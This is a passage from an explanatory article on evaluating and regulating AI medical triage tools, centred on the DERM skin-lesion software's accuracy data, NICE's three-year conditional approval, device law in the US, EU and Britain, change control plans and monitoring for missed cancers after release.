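The paper's abstract gives only the first and last rows, which make version B look better in every way. The middle row shows that version B labelled a larger share of the lesions that needed referral as benign, 123 of 1,018 (12.1%) compared with 134 of 2,117 (6.3%) for version A. None of the 123 was a known cancer, and most precancers never turn into one, so the trade-off may well have been worth making. But hospitals should have been able to weigh it up, and nothing in the abstract showed that there was one.

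During the study, consultant dermatologists working with the company also checked every patient whom DERM had marked for discharge. They overturned 583 of version A's 1,561 discharges, and 12 of those patients had skin cancer. They overturned 734 of version B's 1,783 discharges and found no cancers. The paper's discussion gives the cancer rate among version A's overturned discharges as 1.2%, but that is the figure for West Suffolk alone. The rate for both hospitals together is 2.1%.

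Thomas and colleagues conclude that hospitals can safely drop the second read. Version B labelled none of the 248 cancers benign, which is encouraging. But by the rule of three, a tool that labelled 1.2% of cancers benign would still have had about a 5% chance of making no such errors in a sample of that size.

### Three years of conditional use

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. Its committee at first recommended only more research on DERM. A panel then considered complaints that the committee had not followed NICE's process. The final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (NICE, 2025), allows hospitals to use DERM for three years from May 2025 while the company gathers evidence. The company must report to NICE every year, and NICE can withdraw the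 guidance if the company isn't producing the evidence. After three years, NICE will decide whether DERM should be used routinely.

The pressure to free up dermatologists' time partly explains why NICE did not wait. British dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected cancer, and only 6% of those patients have it.

NICE wants to know how accurate DERM is compared with dermatologists who assess the same kind of pictures remotely, how many face-to-face appointments it saves, and what share of referred lesions it can assess. DERM can't assess some lesions, including those hidden by hair, under a nail, or on the palms and soles. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible.

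The committee had two studies that directly compared DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists. In one, DERM detected 94.0% of cancers and remote dermatologists detected 97.0%, which is consistent with DERM missing four of 67 cancers and the dermatologists missing two. In the other, DERM detected 96.0% and dermatologists who saw the patients in person detected 93.8%, but DERM correctly ruled out cancer in only 45.0% of the noncancerous lesions, compared with 77.4% for the dermatologists. Neither study tested for equivalence, but the committee agreed that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, because the confidence intervals overlapped.

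That is true, but it is weak support for letting DERM work alone. If DERM and the remote dermatologists missed different cancers in the first study, the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from DERM being 10 percentage points worse to 4 points better. The approval therefore left open whether DERM is good enough to work alone, and the three years of further evidence have to settle that.

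NICE also requires a healthcare professional to review DERM's assessment of anyone with black or brown skin. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, 94 lesions with a final diagnosis were on the two darkest skin types, and only one was an invasive cancer. DERM referred it, but one cancer is far too few to estimate sensitivity. Newer company data also showed no missed cancers in these patients, but NICE still considered the numbers too small. Some evidence was lost because staff had not recorded skin type for 44% of the lesions in the two-hospital study. NICE's experts advised measuring skin colour with an instrument in future, because the Fitzpatrick scale is less accurate.

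NHS England's response, *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, adds that patients should give informed consent, and that each new site should consider starting with a second read, to be dropped once there is "local confidence". It sets no threshold for that confidence, although Thomas and colleagues had suggested that DERM should meet its target sensitivity for at least six months at two or more sites. For patients with black or brown skin, NHS England wants the second read to continue for the full three years.

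### The independent assessment

Researchers at the University of York had assessed DERM for NICE, and published their full report, *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues), in February 2026. Using company data on lesions seen in Birmingham and London up to September 2023, they estimate that DERM working alone would roughly halve the number of referrals to a dermatologist. But it would also discharge patients with malignant lesions, which would make up just under 1% of all lesions assessed. Most of these missed cancers would be basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread. Missed melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas would make up about 0.2% of all lesions.

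NHS England counted over 650,000 people referred to the urgent pathway in 2023/24. If DERM assessed one lesion each for three-quarters of them, a rate of 0.8% would mean about 3,900 cancers discharged a year, including about 1,000 of the more dangerous kinds. Dermatologists miss cancers too, so many of these might have gone undetected anyway. The number is unknown because none of the studies included further tests on patients whom dermatologists discharged.

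Walton and colleagues also found strong resistance to leaving dermatologists out, particularly among clinicians. In a survey in Leicestershire, 17% of consultants were confident that AI could reliably tell benign lesions from malignant ones, and 17% agreed that nobody needed to review the lesions DERM had classified as benign. The report gives no response rate, but all its percentages for these consultants are 17% or 33%, which would fit a survey of six people.

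Patients were more willing. Most of the 266 who answered a questionnaire in London would rather have a computer assess their lesion than wait weeks for a dermatologist, although they preferred AI that helped doctors to AI that replaced them. Lay members of NICE's committee worried that people discharged by AI alone might distrust the result and go back to their GP. If many did, DERM would save doctors less time than the models predict.

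### How intended use decides the evidence

Before a company can certify a medical device, it has to state the device's intended use. The evidence has to support that use, and a good result for one use doesn't carry over to another. NICE planned to assess a second skin tool, Moleanalyzer Pro, alongside DERM. It dropped Moleanalyzer Pro because the maker intends it to help doctors decide whether to biopsy a pigmented lesion, and NICE was looking for a tool to sort urgent referrals.

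A device's intended use also determines its class, which determines how closely its evidence is reviewed from outside the company. In Europe and Britain, the maker of an ordinary Class I device certifies it without outside review. Devices in Classes IIa, IIb and III need a certificate from an independent body, and Class III devices get the most scrutiny. DERM was in Class I when it began sorting cancer referrals in Birmingham. It moved to Class IIa in June 2022, after an approved body had examined the company's quality system and technical documents. By May 2025 it had a Class III certificate, although its job had hardly changed since it was in Class I.

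The table compares DERM with SkinVision, as it was certified when researchers tested it in Basel, and with ChatGPT Health.

| | SkinVision in 2021 | DERM in 2025 | ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Rate the cancer risk of a lesion the user photographs | Decide which referred lesions a dermatologist needs to see | Help people understand their health; not for diagnosis or treatment |
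| Who checks it as a medical device before release | The maker | An independent body | Nobody |
| What false reassurance could do | Keep someone from seeing a doctor | Send a cancer patient home | Keep someone from seeking care |

The last row is nearly the same for all three, but the checks differ greatly. Before launching ChatGPT Health, OpenAI did not have to show any regulator how often the tool recognises an emergency.

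A disclaimer doesn't always exempt a product from medical device law. US regulators can look at advertising and other evidence of what the maker intends, and EU law counts promotional material as well as the instructions. However, a company can sincerely avoid any claim to diagnose and still know that millions of people will ask its chatbot about chest pain. Intended use is a poor guide to risk when users choose the purpose themselves, though it works well for a product like DERM, which trained staff use for one purpose.

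### The law in the United States, the European Union and Britain

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians, but not software that advises patients or analyses medical images. However, under its September 2022 policy on mobile medical apps, the FDA does not intend to actively regulate symptom checkers that use a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a professional. A simple questionnaire can therefore reach American users without FDA review. The policy doesn't cover apps that analyse photographs for signs of melanoma.

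The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, is stricter. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It rises to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A 2023 amendment lets some apps that were self-certified under the older rules stay on the market until the end of 2028, as long as their makers applied for the new certificate in time and don't significantly change the design or purpose. A buyer may therefore find similar app store descriptions for a self-certified app and one that has passed an outside review.

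Britain accepts either its own UKCA mark or the European CE mark, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*. The government's *Implementation of the future regulations* (2026) reports that since 16 June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to collect safety data once a device is in use, report serious incidents and review their data periodically.

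Rules on what happens before release are still changing. In May 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published draft regulations that would give devices approved in the United States, Canada or Australia a faster route into Britain. They would also require a maker's claims to match the device's stated purpose (MHRA, 2026). That should stop a company from certifying an app as a mole diary and advertising it as a cancer detector. The requirement would not affect people who use a general chatbot for something its maker never claimed. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the draft closely follows EU law, but Hill Dickinson reports criticism of how it handles software classification.

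In September 2026, a national commission on AI in healthcare made 44 recommendations, which the government accepted in full the following month. One is for staged authorisation, under which the NHS could use a promising tool early, under close supervision, while its maker gathers evidence. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares this to the plates on a British learner driver's car. NICE already has a similar arrangement for DERM. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the MHRA will consult in 2027 on which AI products count as medical devices and in which class, so British developers may face different requirements within a few years.

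### Why an approved figure goes stale

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission's main objection to the current system is that it was designed for products that change little. An accuracy figure describes one version of the software, tested on certain patients with certain equipment, and all three can change while the advertised figure stays the same.

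New versions are the most obvious problem. DERM does not learn during use, but the company replaces the software from time to time. When Walton and colleagues assessed it, the version in use was newer than those tested in any of the three accuracy studies and had different cut-offs. They searched the literature in November 2023, but their report did not appear until February 2026.

Results can also shift without any announced update. In the two-hospital study, version B labelled 246 of 248 cancers as cancer (99.2%). In the larger set of company data, which Walton and colleagues assume also came from version B, sensitivity was 96.1% (95% interval 95.4% to 96.8%). That is about one missed cancer in 26, compared with about one in 120 in the two-hospital study. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The later patients may have had less typical cancers, or the two analyses may have counted differently.

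The camera also affects accuracy, which varied between the three phones tested in one of the DERM studies. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, a routine audit found that staff had taken a small number of pictures with an unapproved lens, even though they were trained and had standard equipment. A home app has to work with whatever phones and lighting its users have.

Few studies have followed a symptom checker for years in the same place. Harada's *Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List* (2024) followed a questionnaire from the Japanese company Ubie, which patients at a hospital in Nagano completed on a tablet in the waiting room. It compares the checker's list of ten possible diagnoses with the final diagnoses of 381 patients whom the hospital admitted within 30 days.

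The list included the right diagnosis for 44.3% of patients in the first year, 44.4% in the second and 47.8% in the third. According to its developer, feedback from more than 1,500 medical institutions had improved the product. Harada concludes that accuracy did not improve, but the third year had only 90 patients, and the 95% interval for the change since the first year runs from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 16. Accuracy may therefore have stayed the same, or become a good deal better or worse. The developer didn't disclose how its algorithm had changed, so nobody could match the results to particular versions.

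The differences between types of patient were much clearer. The right diagnosis was on the list for 55% of patients with common diseases and 24% of those with uncommon ones. When the symptoms were atypical for the disease, it was listed for only 12 of 83 patients. A checker's overall accuracy could therefore fall when a hospital starts to see more unusual cases, even if the software hasn't changed.

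### Updates agreed in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a company release planned updates to approved software without a new application. The company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result would count as a pass, and what could go wrong. If the regulator accepts the plan, the company can release any update that fits it, but any other change needs a fresh review. This is a compromise between reviewing every update in full, which would keep old and possibly worse software in use for months, and reviewing none, which could let a company replace the approved product with one that regulators had not reviewed.

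Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise such plans in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. Britain is behind, as the MHRA promised to publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026. Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026* advises companies to check whether their own processes for changing software could support a plan.

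Whether an update passes depends on which results the plan covers. If a plan for DERM had allowed any update that kept sensitivity for cancer above 95% and cleared more benign lesions, version B would have passed easily. It would have failed if the plan had also limited the fall in the share of cancers, precancers and atypical moles referred to two percentage points, because that share fell from 93.7% to 87.9%. Releasing version B might still have been justified, but the company would have needed a regulator's agreement.

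The plan should also provide for fresh test cases, because a developer who checks every new version on the same 500 cases will gradually favour versions that happen to suit them. For a chatbot, the plan should cover the instructions and search sources as well as the model. A developer who rents the model from another company also needs a guarantee that the supplier won't change it without warning.

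### Finding the diagnoses a tool has missed

Missed diagnoses are much harder to count after release than false alarms, which come to light when the patient sees a doctor who finds nothing wrong. If an app tells someone that a mole is harmless, that person has little reason to see a doctor. If the mole turns out to be melanoma two years later, the doctor who diagnoses it may never learn that the patient used the app.

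Thomas and colleagues looked for patients who returned with the same lesion and proved to have cancer. They found none among those discharged during the study, and report a sensitivity of 100% for the whole service. But about 2,000 patients were discharged because DERM and the second reader both classified their lesions as benign, and almost none of these patients were checked again. The researchers also counted a cancer as missed only if the patient returned within six months. Before July 2021, patients in Birmingham had returned with four lesions that proved to be cancer. DERM had not cleared any of the four, and only one was seen again within six months.

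If no patients return to a service with a missed cancer, that is only weak evidence that it has missed none. If a service has missed 20 cancers and each patient independently has a 10% chance of returning to it within six months, the chance that none of them does is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. With ten missed cancers it is 35%.

As in an accuracy study, it is better to search later medical records than to wait for patients to return. For skin cancer, the search should include cancer registries and other hospitals' pathology records, and cover at least a year or two. The right period depends on the illness. For chest pain, searching emergency admissions and deaths over the following days and weeks would find most of the serious illnesses the tool missed. Extending the search beyond that would pick up more new illnesses that the tool could not have recognised.

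A service can also recheck a random sample of the patients its software has cleared. If dermatologists examined 1,000 such patients cleared by DERM and found ten cancers, the 95% interval for the true rate of missed cancers would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. That range is narrow enough to show whether the tool is roughly as safe as its maker thinks, and the recheck leaves most of the dermatologists' time free. The sample has to be random because rechecking only the cases that look doubtful would reveal little about those the software misclassified with high confidence.

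Each record needs enough detail to explain a miss once somebody finds it:

- the software version, and the phone or other equipment
- everything the user entered, including photographs, and the exact advice they received
- age, skin colour and other characteristics that might affect accuracy
- whether the user followed the advice, and where they went for care
- cases that the tool refused or failed to assess

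A panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert reviews each known miss by DERM. Version A labelled three rare cancers benign. Two of them were melanomas under the skin that could not be seen on the surface. The panel decided that staff should not have given these two lesions to DERM, a mistake that retraining the algorithm would not have fixed.

A hospital should also start collecting data before it introduces the tool. Birmingham and West Suffolk had no reliable figures for the number of biopsies or discharges before they introduced DERM, so Thomas and colleagues could not say what difference it had made.

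Home symptom checkers are the hardest to monitor, because the company may know nothing about a user except an email address. Britain's stricter reporting duties don't solve this, since a company can report only the incidents it hears about. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) notes that the next phase of AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for trying out ways to regulate AI devices, will focus on monitoring after release. Companies could try asking users, before giving them any advice, for permission to check their medical records later. Many would refuse, and those who agreed would differ from the rest. But even if only one user in 20 agreed, a company with a million users could follow 50,000 of them, including some who were told to stay at home and never contacted it again.
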